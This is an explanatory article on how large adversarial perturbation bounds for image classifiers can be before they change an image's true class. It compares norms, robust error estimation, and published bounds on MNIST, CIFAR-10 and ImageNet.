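# How large an adversarial perturbation can be before the input changes its true class

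## What a perturbation bound is supposed to guarantee

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "deer". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's research groups independently found an effective way to construct such inputs, with alterations that could be too slight for a person to notice. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the classifier changes its answer while people still recognise the original class.

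If somebody paints a deer over the frog and the classifier labels the result "deer", the classifier is right, because the image's true class has changed. The true class is the one that competent human judges would assign, or that a known data distribution fixes, regardless of the classifier's output. Researchers cannot show every altered image to a person, since a single experiment may produce millions, so they cap the size of the alteration and assume that anything under the cap leaves the true class unchanged. The alteration is called the perturbation, and the cap is the perturbation bound, written ε. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty papers that followed the same rules, in which the attacker receives an image from the data and may change it in any way as long as the size of the change stays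 within ε.

Most of the experiments use three image datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and nearly all of their pixels are close to pure black or pure white. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet contains about 14 million larger photographs, and most experiments use a version with a thousand classes. Computers usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A bound of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets each value move up or down by up to eight of the 255 steps.

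### Norms and the ball around an image

A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number. If an attacker changes a three-pixel greyscale image from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), the perturbation is the difference, (0, 0.3, −0.4). Its size depends on which norm is used.

| Norm | Rule | Size of (0, 0.3, −0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Max-norm (L-infinity) | largest change to any single value | 0.4 |
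| Euclidean norm (L2) | square root of the summed squared changes | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| L0 norm | number of values that change at all | 2 |

(L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation does not double the count, but the name has stuck.)

The ball around an image is the set of all images within ε of it. For an image with three pixels, the ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε under the max-norm and a solid sphere of radius ε under the Euclidean norm. Under L0 with a bound of 1, it is three lines that cross at the image, because any one pixel can take any value while the other two stay fixed.

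Real images have many more coordinates (a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072), and there the norms come apart. For a perturbation δ of *d* values, as Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, point out,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

A perturbation bound is meaningful only if its norm is specified. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, for example, produces a perturbation with a max-norm of 0.031 and a Euclidean norm of 1.74. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers built to withstand perturbations, uses a max-norm bound of 8/255 and a Euclidean bound of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and a max-norm bound of 4/255 for ImageNet, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The max-norm is the usual choice, and an early argument for it is based on the limited precision of pixel values.

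### Robust error, and how researchers estimate it

The classifier's answer on image *x* is *f*(*x*), and the true class of *x* is *y*. Ordinary error is the share of images for which *f*(*x*) differs from *y*. Robust error is stricter because it counts an image as wrong if the classifier gives a wrong answer anywhere in the image's ball.

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

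The term in braces equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The maximum gives the result for the worst perturbation in the ball, and the expectation averages over images from the data. Robust accuracy is one minus this average. The formula uses the original image's class, *y*, for every δ, on the assumption that no perturbation in the ball changes the true class.

Nobody can try every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, so researchers search it with the classifier's gradient. For each pixel value, the gradient shows which direction of change would raise the loss, a measure of how wrong the answer is, and how strongly. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives that, to a first approximation, this step raises the loss by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute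 values. Thousands of tiny changes can therefore add up to a different answer. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness because a better search might have succeeded, so accuracy measured under attack is an upper estimate of robust accuracy.

Adversarial training puts the same search inside the learning process. At each step an attack perturbs the training images, and the classifier then learns from the perturbed images with their original labels. With θ for the network's adjustable parameters and *L* for the loss, the aim is

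$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The method lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the CIFAR-10 classifiers on RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a related design and found that the classifiers trained for the 8/255 bound were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. The most robust of them labels 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The 18-point difference counts as failure only if the perturbations that caused it left the true class unchanged.

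Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof that the classifier gives one answer throughout the ball. In randomised smoothing, a widely used method, the classifier labels many copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the most frequent label becomes the answer. If that label has a probability of at least *p*<sub>A</sub> and the runner-up at most *p*<sub>B</sub>, the answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

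$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The proof covers the classifier's answer and nothing else. Whether every image within 0.64 still shows the same object is a separate question.

### The labelling oracle and the distance to another class

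Defining precisely when a perturbation changes an input's true class requires an oracle that gives the true class of any input, including inputs no camera would produce. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) uses such an oracle to define adversarial examples. Its oracle is a noise-free decision process that produces the correct labels for one task, often in practice a group of human annotators. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) use a labelling oracle *O* that returns either a class or the symbol ⊥, which means that the input has no class.

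A perturbation can then have three results:

- **The class stays the same.** The perturbation is label-preserving, and a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake.
- **The image moves into another class.** Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. The classifier ought to change its answer too, and where it does not, the image is an invariance example.
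- **No recognisable class remains.** The digit has become a blot, and no answer is right. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, accordingly set no requirement for such images.

The class-change distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that moves an image into another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

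The size of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's true class, ε*, depends on the norm and the image. For example, a 3 whose open side is nearly closed needs a smaller change to become an 8 than a plain upright 1 does. A single bound for a whole data set must therefore be smaller than the smallest ε* in the set, not just the average, to guarantee that no allowed perturbation changes an image's true class.

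The definition also leaves out ⊥, so a bound below ε* excludes other classes but not blots. Under the max-norm, for example, every value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so at a bound of 0.5 the ball around every image in every data set contains the same blank grey rectangle.

### Bounds that are too small and bounds that are too large

Fawzi and colleagues use a toy task that shows both errors in two-by-two-pixel images. Each image contains one bright line, either vertical or horizontal. Every pixel is also 0.05 brighter in vertical images and 0.05 darker in horizontal ones. Suppose the true class is the direction of the line, which is what a person would notice.

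A linear classifier that adds up the four pixels labels every image correctly, because the images of vertical lines are slightly brighter overall. A Euclidean perturbation of 0.1, spread evenly across the pixels, removes that difference and makes the classifier fail. A quadratic classifier that compares rows with columns works until the perturbation reaches 0.71. At that distance, half the brightness at one end of the line has moved to the diagonally opposite pixel and the picture is exactly halfway between vertical and horizontal, so ε* is about 0.71.

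With a bound of 0.05, the pixel-adding classifier has a robust error of zero even though it has learned nothing about lines, because the perturbation that would make it fail is larger than the bound. With a bound of 0.3, it fails on every image and the line-reading classifier on none, which is the result the test should give. With a bound of 0.8, a perturbation can make the line in the other direction the stronger one, which changes the true class. The line-reading classifier correctly changes its label, but the test counts this as an error, so its robust error rises to 100%.

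The same thing happens in training, where the effects are worse because the model learns from the wrong label. Addepalli and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 frog that looks partly like a deer after a perturbation of 16/255, but ordinary adversarial training still labels it "frog".

In the toy task, any bound between 0.1 and 0.71 separates a bad classifier from a good one, but photographs may not have such a range. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm is imperceptible. A Euclidean bound large enough to include that noise therefore also includes the pineapple, which changes the true class.

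A better measure of distance would solve this problem only if, for every image *x*, it placed all images of the same class nearer to *x* than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Given the measure, one could keep one labelled image of each class and always classify a new image correctly by assigning it to the class of the nearest one. A bound in a simple norm can therefore cover only part of the label-preserving perturbations, and the practical question is how large that part can get before the bound also includes perturbations that change the class.

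### "Imperceptible" is a different requirement

Papers often justify a bound because nobody can see the change. This is a stricter condition than keeping the true class, and the two are easy to confuse. For instance, *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) introduces an "undetectability" constraint but formulates it as requiring that the oracle's answer stay the same. Adding a bright red border to a photograph of a frog would satisfy that formula, even though anyone could see the change.

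Gilmer and colleagues distinguish "indistinguishable" perturbations from "content-preserving" ones. Their example of the latter is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or put a large background around it. Viewers see the change at once but don't mind, because it is still the same match. Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real system whose attackers would need strictly indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling case.

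When people decide the true class, an imperceptible perturbation effectively preserves it, because someone who cannot tell two images apart has no reason to label them differently. This reasoning fails when a data distribution determines the class. If the true class in the toy task depended on overall brightness instead of the line's direction, a barely visible change of slightly more than 0.05 per pixel would move an image into the other class.

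Imperceptibility is also a poor guide to how large the bound should be. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a whole picture by one pixel is subtle to the eye but, for most images, a large perturbation in any of these norms. They add that what people detect depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences, so published judgements vary. Addepalli and colleagues call 8/255 imperceptible on CIFAR-10. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that perturbations within the same bound are visible on close inspection in a minority of its images. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and decided by majority vote that a max-norm of 16/255, twice the usual figure, counted as imperceptible.

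Researchers still impose the two requirements together. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on six data sets and used a bound of 8/255 for five of them, citing its use in all previous work. For the sixth, greyscale images of kidney tissue, they cut the bound to 3/255 to keep the perturbations imperceptible and to avoid accidentally changing an image's true label.

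## Arguments for a norm: sensor precision, max-norm and equal Euclidean norm

Szegedy and colleagues (2013) measured perturbations with the Euclidean norm but derived no bound on their size. In Fawzi and colleagues' reading, the group judged a classifier fragile when the average successful perturbation, divided by √*d*, looked small enough, and values up to about 0.1 seem to have qualified. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a reason for choosing a particular norm and bound.

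### Changes too small for the sensor

Digital images usually discard all detail finer than 1/255 of the range of pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it is not rational for a classifier to change its answer when every pixel value changes by less than that, because the sensor or the file would have discarded the difference. This limit applies to each value separately, so only the largest change matters, which is what the max-norm measures.

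A Euclidean bound can't impose the same condition. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 gives a Euclidean norm of 0.217. A perturbation of the same norm could instead change a single value by about 55/255, which any camera would record.

The perturbation in the paper's best-known example is right at the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted every value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, the size of the smallest bit on the scale that the network, GoogLeNet, uses internally. GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda", with 57.7% confidence, to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence.

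Goodfellow and colleagues limit the argument to problems with well-separated classes, a condition it needs. One step almost never changes what a picture shows, but 255 steps turn a black picture white. The labelling oracle must therefore give different labels to two images one step apart somewhere on any path from a frog to a deer. The argument works only because ordinary photographs are far from these class boundaries. For the same reason, we cannot repeat the argument to show that eight steps are harmless.

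The same paper nevertheless uses much larger bounds. On MNIST the bound is 0.25, about 64 steps. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.1, after preprocessing that gives the values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. A footnote gives a different reason for the MNIST bound. Each pixel of a digit means either "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should handle perturbations in a range of width 0.5, and people read the altered digits without difficulty. The CIFAR-10 footnote describes the preprocessing but doesn't justify the bound.

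The MNIST defence depends on thresholding. With a bound of 0.25, a blank pixel can rise from 0 to 0.25 and an inked pixel can fall from 1 to 0.75, so a program that counts everything above 0.5 as ink would recover the original digit exactly. The same holds for any bound below 0.5, as long as the original pixels are pure black or white. The argument fails for photographs, where mid-grey is a meaningful value. People also don't read digits by applying a threshold. Researchers have since constructed digits that change class within a bound of 0.3.

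The paper's error rates and its adversarial training both depend on this footnote. With perturbations of size 0.25, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the test digits wrong, and a maxout network, a stronger design, got 89.4% wrong. Adversarial training cut a maxout network's error to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this training as replacing the human labeller with a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". The copied labels are correct only while the perturbations are too small to change the true class.

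Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the max-norm a "reasonable but arbitrary choice". They note that changing one corner pixel by ε and changing the whole picture by ε have the same max-norm, although a viewer would notice the second change far more. This difference doesn't matter when ε is below one sensor step, since neither change would be recorded, but it does matter at 64 steps, so preferring the max-norm there needs a different argument.

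### Three perturbations of Euclidean norm 3.96

In *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a guest lecture at Berkeley, Goodfellow (2016) showed three perturbations of MNIST digits, all with a Euclidean norm of 3.96. One changed the true class, a random one left it unchanged, and the third turned the digit into what he called a "rubbish class", an image of nothing in particular. He noted on the slide that 3.96 is actually small and that "we typically use 7". This is consistent with the 2014 bound of 0.25 per pixel, since changing all 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 digit by 0.25 gives a Euclidean norm of 0.25 × 28 = 7.

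The perturbations in this comparison have the same Euclidean norm and differ only in direction. As with the goldfinch and the pineapple, any Euclidean bound that allows the random perturbation also allows the other two.

A perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 3.96 can flip 15 pixels completely from ink to blank or back, since 3.96² is about 15.7. In the right places, those flips can remove part of a stroke or close a gap. Another perturbation with the same norm can change all 784 pixels by 3.96/28 = 0.1414 each, which puts a faint grey haze over the digit but leaves it perfectly readable.

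Goodfellow had already made the comparison in a 2015 lecture in Montreal, and Fawzi and colleagues report the rest of the argument. The Euclidean ball of radius 3.96 contains both a natural 3 and a natural 7, so staying within this bound does not guarantee that the class stays the same. Goodfellow then took 0.1414 as the corresponding max-norm bound and found that it blocked the earlier attempts to change the class. A 3 becomes a 7 only if some of its ink disappears, and under this bound a fully inked pixel can't fall below 0.86. Goodfellow concluded that the max-norm was the better choice.

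### Comparing balls of equal volume

Fawzi and colleagues object that the result was certain to favour the max-norm. The Euclidean norm is never more than √*d* times the max-norm, so the max-norm ball, a cube, lies inside the Euclidean ball that Goodfellow compared it with. The Euclidean ball therefore contains every bad image in the cube. For MNIST, the cube fills only about one part in 10<sup>245</sup> of the Euclidean ball's volume, which leaves a great deal of room for other bad images.

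The comparison can just as easily favour the Euclidean norm. A Euclidean ball of radius η lies inside the cube of max-norm η, so using the same η for both would make the Euclidean norm look safer. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that a norm is neither valid nor invalid until the perturbation size is specified. They propose giving the ball and the cube the same volume.

They state the resulting conversion factor without the derivation, which is short. The cube's volume is (2η)<sup>*d*</sup>. A Euclidean ball of radius *r* has the volume

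$$V=\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\,r^d\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi d}}\left(\frac{2\pi e}{d}\right)^{d/2} r^d ,$$

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions and the approximation is Stirling's formula. Let the radius be *r* = *c*η√*d*, with *c* unknown. Setting the two volumes equal cancels η:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi d}}\,\big(2\pi e\,c^2\big)^{d/2}=2^d .$$

Now take the *d*-th root of both sides. The factor involving √(π*d*) approaches 1 as *d* grows, which leaves *c*√(2π*e*) = 2, so

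$$c=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi e}}\approx 0.48 .$$

With 784 pixels the exact value is already 0.486. The max-norm bound that matches a Euclidean norm of 3.96 is therefore 0.1414/0.48, or about 0.3, rather than 0.1414, so the digits may change roughly twice as much.

Although their correction removes an unfair advantage, Fawzi and colleagues still think the max-norm is probably the better norm for MNIST. They think it might still block the change from 3 to 7 because the images are essentially binary.

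Equal volume is a debatable standard. The two balls have the same volume but hardly overlap. A random point in the cube has a Euclidean norm of about 0.58η√*d*, which puts it outside the Euclidean ball, while a random point in the Euclidean ball breaks the max-norm limit at about 30 of its 784 pixels. Nearly all the points in either ball are the original digit plus noise. The images that matter, those that look like another digit, are a negligible share of both balls, and equal volume does not make their number equal.

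### The sports balls

Fawzi and colleagues also give an example in which the max-norm does worse. The task is to classify drawings of sports balls. One drawing shows a basketball, another a soccer ball, and a third an umbrella, which belongs to no class. Black pixels have the value 0, white pixels 1 and light grey pixels about 0.9. The drawings differ only in which areas are white and which are light grey, so no pixel differs by as much as 0.11 between any two of them.

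A max-norm bound of 0.11 therefore fails, because the max-norm ball around the basketball image contains both the soccer ball and the umbrella. The Euclidean ball of equal volume has a radius of 0.0532√*d* and excludes both. Since no pixel differs by more than 0.11, each image must differ from the basketball in at least 23% of its pixels to fall outside that radius. The Euclidean norm adds up the squares of these small differences over all pixels, whereas the max-norm measures only the largest difference.

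Digits are the opposite case, since a 3 and a 7 differ by full contrast in a few pixels. The max-norm suits classes like these, while the Euclidean norm suits classes that differ weakly in many places. Any norm can keep the class fixed if the bound is small enough, and a max-norm bound of 0.05 would keep the sports balls in separate classes too. But a poorly suited norm needs a smaller bound, which also excludes more harmless perturbations.

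Fawzi and colleagues conclude that no norm is best for every task and call for research into new ones. For their experiments, they chose the Euclidean norm, with a bound of one tenth of the average distance from a training image to the nearest image of the opposite class.

### Converting bounds between norms and image sizes

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give a general rule for converting a bound. The *p*-norm of a perturbation is the *p*-th root of the sum of its values' absolute sizes, each raised to the power *p*. With *p* = 2 this is the Euclidean norm, and as *p* grows without limit it becomes the max-norm. If each of *d* values changes by ε<sub>∞</sub>, the sum is *d* times ε<sub>∞</sub> to the power *p*, and the root gives

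$$\varepsilon_p=\varepsilon_\infty\,d^{1/p}.$$

For the Euclidean norm, the factor is √*d*. Applied to the standard max-norm bounds, the rule gives these sizes:

| Data set | Values per image | Max-norm bound | Sensor steps of 1/255 | Euclidean norm if every value changes by the full bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 76.5 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 8 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet (224 by 224 pixels) | 150,528 | 4/255 | 4 | 6.09 |

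The conversion rule ε<sub>∞</sub> = ε<sub>2</sub>/√*d* preserves a guarantee that the class stays fixed only when going from a Euclidean bound to a max-norm bound. It does so because the max-norm cube lies inside the Euclidean ball. In Goodfellow's example, a max-norm bound of 0.1414 kept the 3 from becoming a 7, but the converted Euclidean bound of 3.96 did not.

Benchmarks do not follow the rule either. RobustBench's Euclidean bound for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, less than a third of 1.74, the largest Euclidean norm that its max-norm bound of 8/255 allows. A Euclidean bound of about 0.84 would give the two sets of allowed perturbations equal volume. A classifier's two scores on the leaderboard therefore reflect perturbations of different sizes as well as different norms.

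Simon-Gabriel and colleagues offer a second reason for the scaling, based on the ratio of signal to noise. Suppose the perturbation's Euclidean norm must never exceed a fixed fraction ε of the image's own norm, ‖*x*‖<sub>2</sub>. The largest bound in any *p*-norm with *p* ≥ 2 that ensures this is

$$\varepsilon_p=\varepsilon\,\|x\|_2\,d^{1/p-1/2}.$$

For the max-norm, the bound is then ε times the image's root-mean-square pixel value, so it varies between images. If the data are normalised so that pixels have a variance of 1 on average, ‖*x*‖<sub>2</sub> is about √*d* and the bound reduces to the simpler rule. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that bounds scaled this way could correspond to a constant threshold of human perception. They don't test this on people, and they call finding a norm that faithfully reflects perception a separate project.

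Tanay and Griffin had already run a similar experiment on digits. They enlarged the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, added slight noise, and trained a linear classifier on each version. To make the classifiers misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed perturbations with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Per pixel, these are almost the same, 0.16 and 0.155, and Tanay and Griffin judged the perturbations equally visible. The same Euclidean bound would therefore be much stricter per pixel on large images than on small ones, whereas a max-norm bound can stay the same.

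Classifiers become easier to fool as images grow, even under a fixed max-norm bound. When training starts, each of the *d* entries in a typical network's gradient is about 1/√*d* in size. A max-norm attack shifts every input value in the harmful direction, so the total effect grows like *d*/√*d* = √*d*. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether this holds after training by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256, copying neighbouring pixels. The networks' vulnerability rose with √*d*, although strong adversarial training eventually removed the effect. The attacks stayed within 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one sensor step and well below the limit Goodfellow and colleagues had argued for.

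Enlarging a picture by copying its pixels does not change what it shows. If a perturbation turns the small frog into a deer, the same perturbation enlarged in the same way turns the large frog into a deer, with the same max-norm. The extra vulnerability therefore comes from the classifiers. Lowering the bound for large images because classifiers can't withstand the old one makes the test easier, without any evidence that the true class changes at a smaller max-norm.

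### How 0.3, 8/255 and 4/255 became standard

The MNIST bound of 0.3 has the most support from earlier work. It is slightly above the 2014 bound of 0.25, and the threshold argument applies to both, since a blank pixel raised to 0.3 is still darker than an inked one lowered to 0.7. Fawzi and colleagues also calculated 0.3, but they did so to compare two norms and didn't propose it as a standard.

Neither of the 2014 arguments supports the bounds for photographs. The bounds of eight steps for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet are both above the sensor's precision, and photographs are not binary. The scaling rule doesn't explain why the ImageNet bound is half the CIFAR-10 bound either, because a max-norm bound should stay the same when the image grows. In 2018, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues chose a smaller bound for their main CIFAR-10 comparison. They used 0.5% of the pixel range, just over one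 step, on the grounds that such changes are invisible to humans.

Lecture notes from MIT advise students to think carefully about the problem before choosing the set of allowed perturbations, because the right choice depends on the domain. Published work more often relies on precedent. A shared bound is practical because two robust accuracies are comparable only if the attacks had the same norm and the same limit. RobustBench, which appeared in 2021, gave researchers fixed figures to report against.

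Both bounds for photographs remain in use. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied how a network's robust accuracy relates to the set of images it confidently assigns to a class. They compared 18 networks using a bound of 8/255, which they called "the most common CIFAR case", and added that such limits often make perturbations imperceptible. They estimated robust accuracy with AutoAttack, the group of attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard also uses. Their results would not have been comparable with the leaderboard's if they had used a different bound.

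The 4/255 bound is now used beyond ImageNet. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, call it commonly used for image data and cite RobustBench. They apply it to five medical data sets, including CT slices and microscope images of tissue, all reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 images are the same size, but RobustBench uses 8/255 for them. Teymourian and colleagues, by contrast, lowered the usual bound for their kidney images. Neither Salvatore's nor Mouton's experiments include handwritten digits, so we can't tell from either paper whether 0.3 is still current.

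The conclusion of one of Mouton and colleagues' experiments depends on the bound. The experiment tested whether networks learn useful patterns that people can't see. They perturbed each training image until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, relabeled it as that class, and trained a second network on the results. On unaltered test images of tissue, the second network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each class) of 59.24%, where guessing would give 11%.

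Mouton and colleagues attribute this to invisible patterns, because a radiologist or other specialist would see the altered images as unchanged but wrongly labelled. But if a perturbation of 4/255 made some of the tissue look like the new class to a pathologist, those labels would be partly right, and the second network could have learned from features people also see.

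## Measurements of distance within and between classes

Researchers can choose a perturbation bound by measuring the distances between images in their data set and setting the bound well below them. This requires neither human judges nor a classifier, and it takes account of how far apart the images are, which copying a bound from earlier papers does not. An intra-class distance is the distance between two examples of the same class, usually averaged over many pairs. An inter-class distance is the distance between examples of different classes, measured either from an example to the nearest one in another class or as an average over many.

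### Average distances

The simplest version of the method has three steps:

1. Sample some images from each class.
2. Measure the distance between every two images, and average the results within each class and between each pair of classes.
3. Set ε well below these averages.

A change much smaller than the usual difference between two frogs should not turn a frog into something else.

*Adversarial Examples*, a blog analysis from Towards Data Science, measured distances within and between classes using 100 random images of each MNIST digit. Under the Euclidean norm, the 2s and the 8s were closer on average to the 1s than to other images of their own digit.

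The arithmetic is simplest for squared distances. Let μ<sub>A</sub> be the average image of class A, and let *V*<sub>A</sub> be the mean squared distance from an image in the class to μ<sub>A</sub>. Two random members of A then have a mean squared distance of 2*V*<sub>A</sub>, while a random member of A and a random member of B have

$$\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|_2^2+V_A+V_B .$$

Members of A are therefore closer to B than to each other whenever ‖μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>‖² + *V*<sub>B</sub> is less than *V*<sub>A</sub>. This can easily happen if A is the 2s and B is the 1s, because a 1 is a single stroke that most people write in much the same way, whereas 2s differ in their loops, slants and tails.

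Under the max-norm, every average distance was 1, because almost any two handwritten digits have at least one pixel that is ink in one and blank in the other, whether or not they show the same number. For this reason, Ding, Lui and colleagues measured Euclidean distances in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019), even though their attacks used the max-norm. For a max-norm bound on MNIST, the method establishes only that ε should be well below 1.

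The usual bound of 0.3 meets that condition. But in a Towards Data Science analysis, mixing a 0 into a 1 without exceeding 0.3 produced an image that looked obviously wrong, and the analysis suggests that some people would call it an abstract symbol. A bound of 0.2 gave similar images. This is one writer's impression rather than an experiment, but it shows that an average distance of 1 doesn't rule out much smaller changes that make the true class unclear.

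The blog analysis uses intra-class distances for a different purpose. If a perturbation could turn one 7 into any other 7, an attacker could replace a correctly classified test image with a misclassified one from the same test set. The attack would then reveal an ordinary error without providing new information about robustness. The distance between two 7s is the right quantity for preventing this, but it doesn't measure how large a perturbation must be to change the true class of a 7.

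### The space between two members of a class

Two images can belong to the same class even though the images on the straight line between them do not. The image halfway between two photographs is their average, pixel by pixel, and looks like a double exposure. For example, averaging a handwritten 1 that leans left with one that leans right produces a faint X.

Distances can be calculated exactly in the two-by-two-pixel task from Fawzi and colleagues. An image with a vertical line in the left column and one with a vertical line in the right column differ by 1 in all four pixels, so their Euclidean distance is 2. The image halfway between them is plain grey, with no line. An image with a vertical line and one with a horizontal line share one bright pixel and one dark pixel, and are only about 1.43 apart. The class-change distance is 0.71, so a bound of 1, half the intra-class distance, would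 allow perturbations that change the class.

The method can also wrongly raise the bound for a varied class, because large intra-class distances seem to justify a large bound. People write 2s in many styles, but that variety does not make any particular 2 harder to turn into another digit.

### Regions built from clusters

Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, used a more careful version, in which the labels help determine the regions. They started with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides data into *k* clusters by assigning each point to the nearest centroid, or cluster average. They set *k* to the number of classes, then repeatedly split any cluster with more than one label until none remained.

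The natural radius of a cluster is the distance from the centroid to its farthest member. Gopinath and colleagues instead used *r*, the average distance from the centroid, because few known examples lie near a cluster's edge and inputs there might belong to another class. They also ignored clusters with few examples for their radius. Their hypothesis is that every input within *r* of the centroid *c* has the cluster's label *l*:

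$$\|x-c\|\le r \;\Rightarrow\; O(x)=l .$$

The 60,000 MNIST training images formed 4,524 clusters of two or more images and 3,029 clusters of one. A cluster of one has a radius of zero, so the method provides no region for about 5% of the images. Gopinath and colleagues examined the ten densest clusters with Reluplex, a program that either proves that a network never favours a given wrong label in a region or returns a counterexample. It found counterexamples for every wrong digit in eight clusters and for all but one wrong digit in each of the other two. The researchers then checked the counterexamples by eye.

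They also tested a network that gives drones turning advice to prevent collisions. It has only five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds, and they had about 2.7 million labelled examples. Of the 40 densest clusters, Reluplex proved 18 safe for every wrong label, and experts in the system agreed. The proofs don't cover the full clusters, because the clusters used Euclidean distance but Reluplex could only handle the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. In five dimensions, an L1 ball fills about 5% of the Euclidean ball with the same radius.

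In six clusters, the network classified some inputs differently from the cluster's label. The network's developers did not accept all of these as mistakes, and they added a requirement that altered inputs have the same heading angle and speeds as nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. Four clusters still contained counterexamples that met this requirement, which the experts judged to be real but unimportant borderline errors.

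Single-label clusters improve on plain averages because known examples of other classes limit their size. However, the balls around neighbouring clusters can still overlap, and the hypothesis about the space between the examples is still an assumption. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that a network's label can match the cluster's and still be wrong for part of the region if the training data are not representative.

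### One tenth of the distance to the nearest other class

The bound that Fawzi and colleagues used, one tenth of the average distance to the nearest image of the opposite class, starts from images that really do belong to another class. Let *D*(*x*) be the Euclidean distance from a training image *x* to the nearest training image of the other class. For *m* training images, the average is

$$\kappa=\frac{D(x_1)+\cdots+D(x_m)}{m},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\kappa}{10}.$$

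Every image was scaled to a Euclidean norm of 1 before measuring, so κ is a fraction of the image's own norm. κ was 0.72 for the digits 4 and 5 in MNIST, which gives a bound of 0.072, and 0.39 for aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10, which gives a bound of 0.039. Before scaling, a CIFAR-10 photograph with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 has a norm of 27.7, so its bound would be about 1.08, roughly twice RobustBench's Euclidean bound of 0.5.

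Fawzi and colleagues assume that a perturbation keeps the class if it is an order of magnitude smaller than κ, without testing this on people. Nothing in the paper supports the factor of ten specifically. The rule works well in their toy task, where κ is 1.43 and the class-change distance is 0.71. The resulting bound of 0.143 is much smaller than that distance but large enough to expose the classifier that merely adds up pixels. Any divisor from about 2 to 14 would also have worked.

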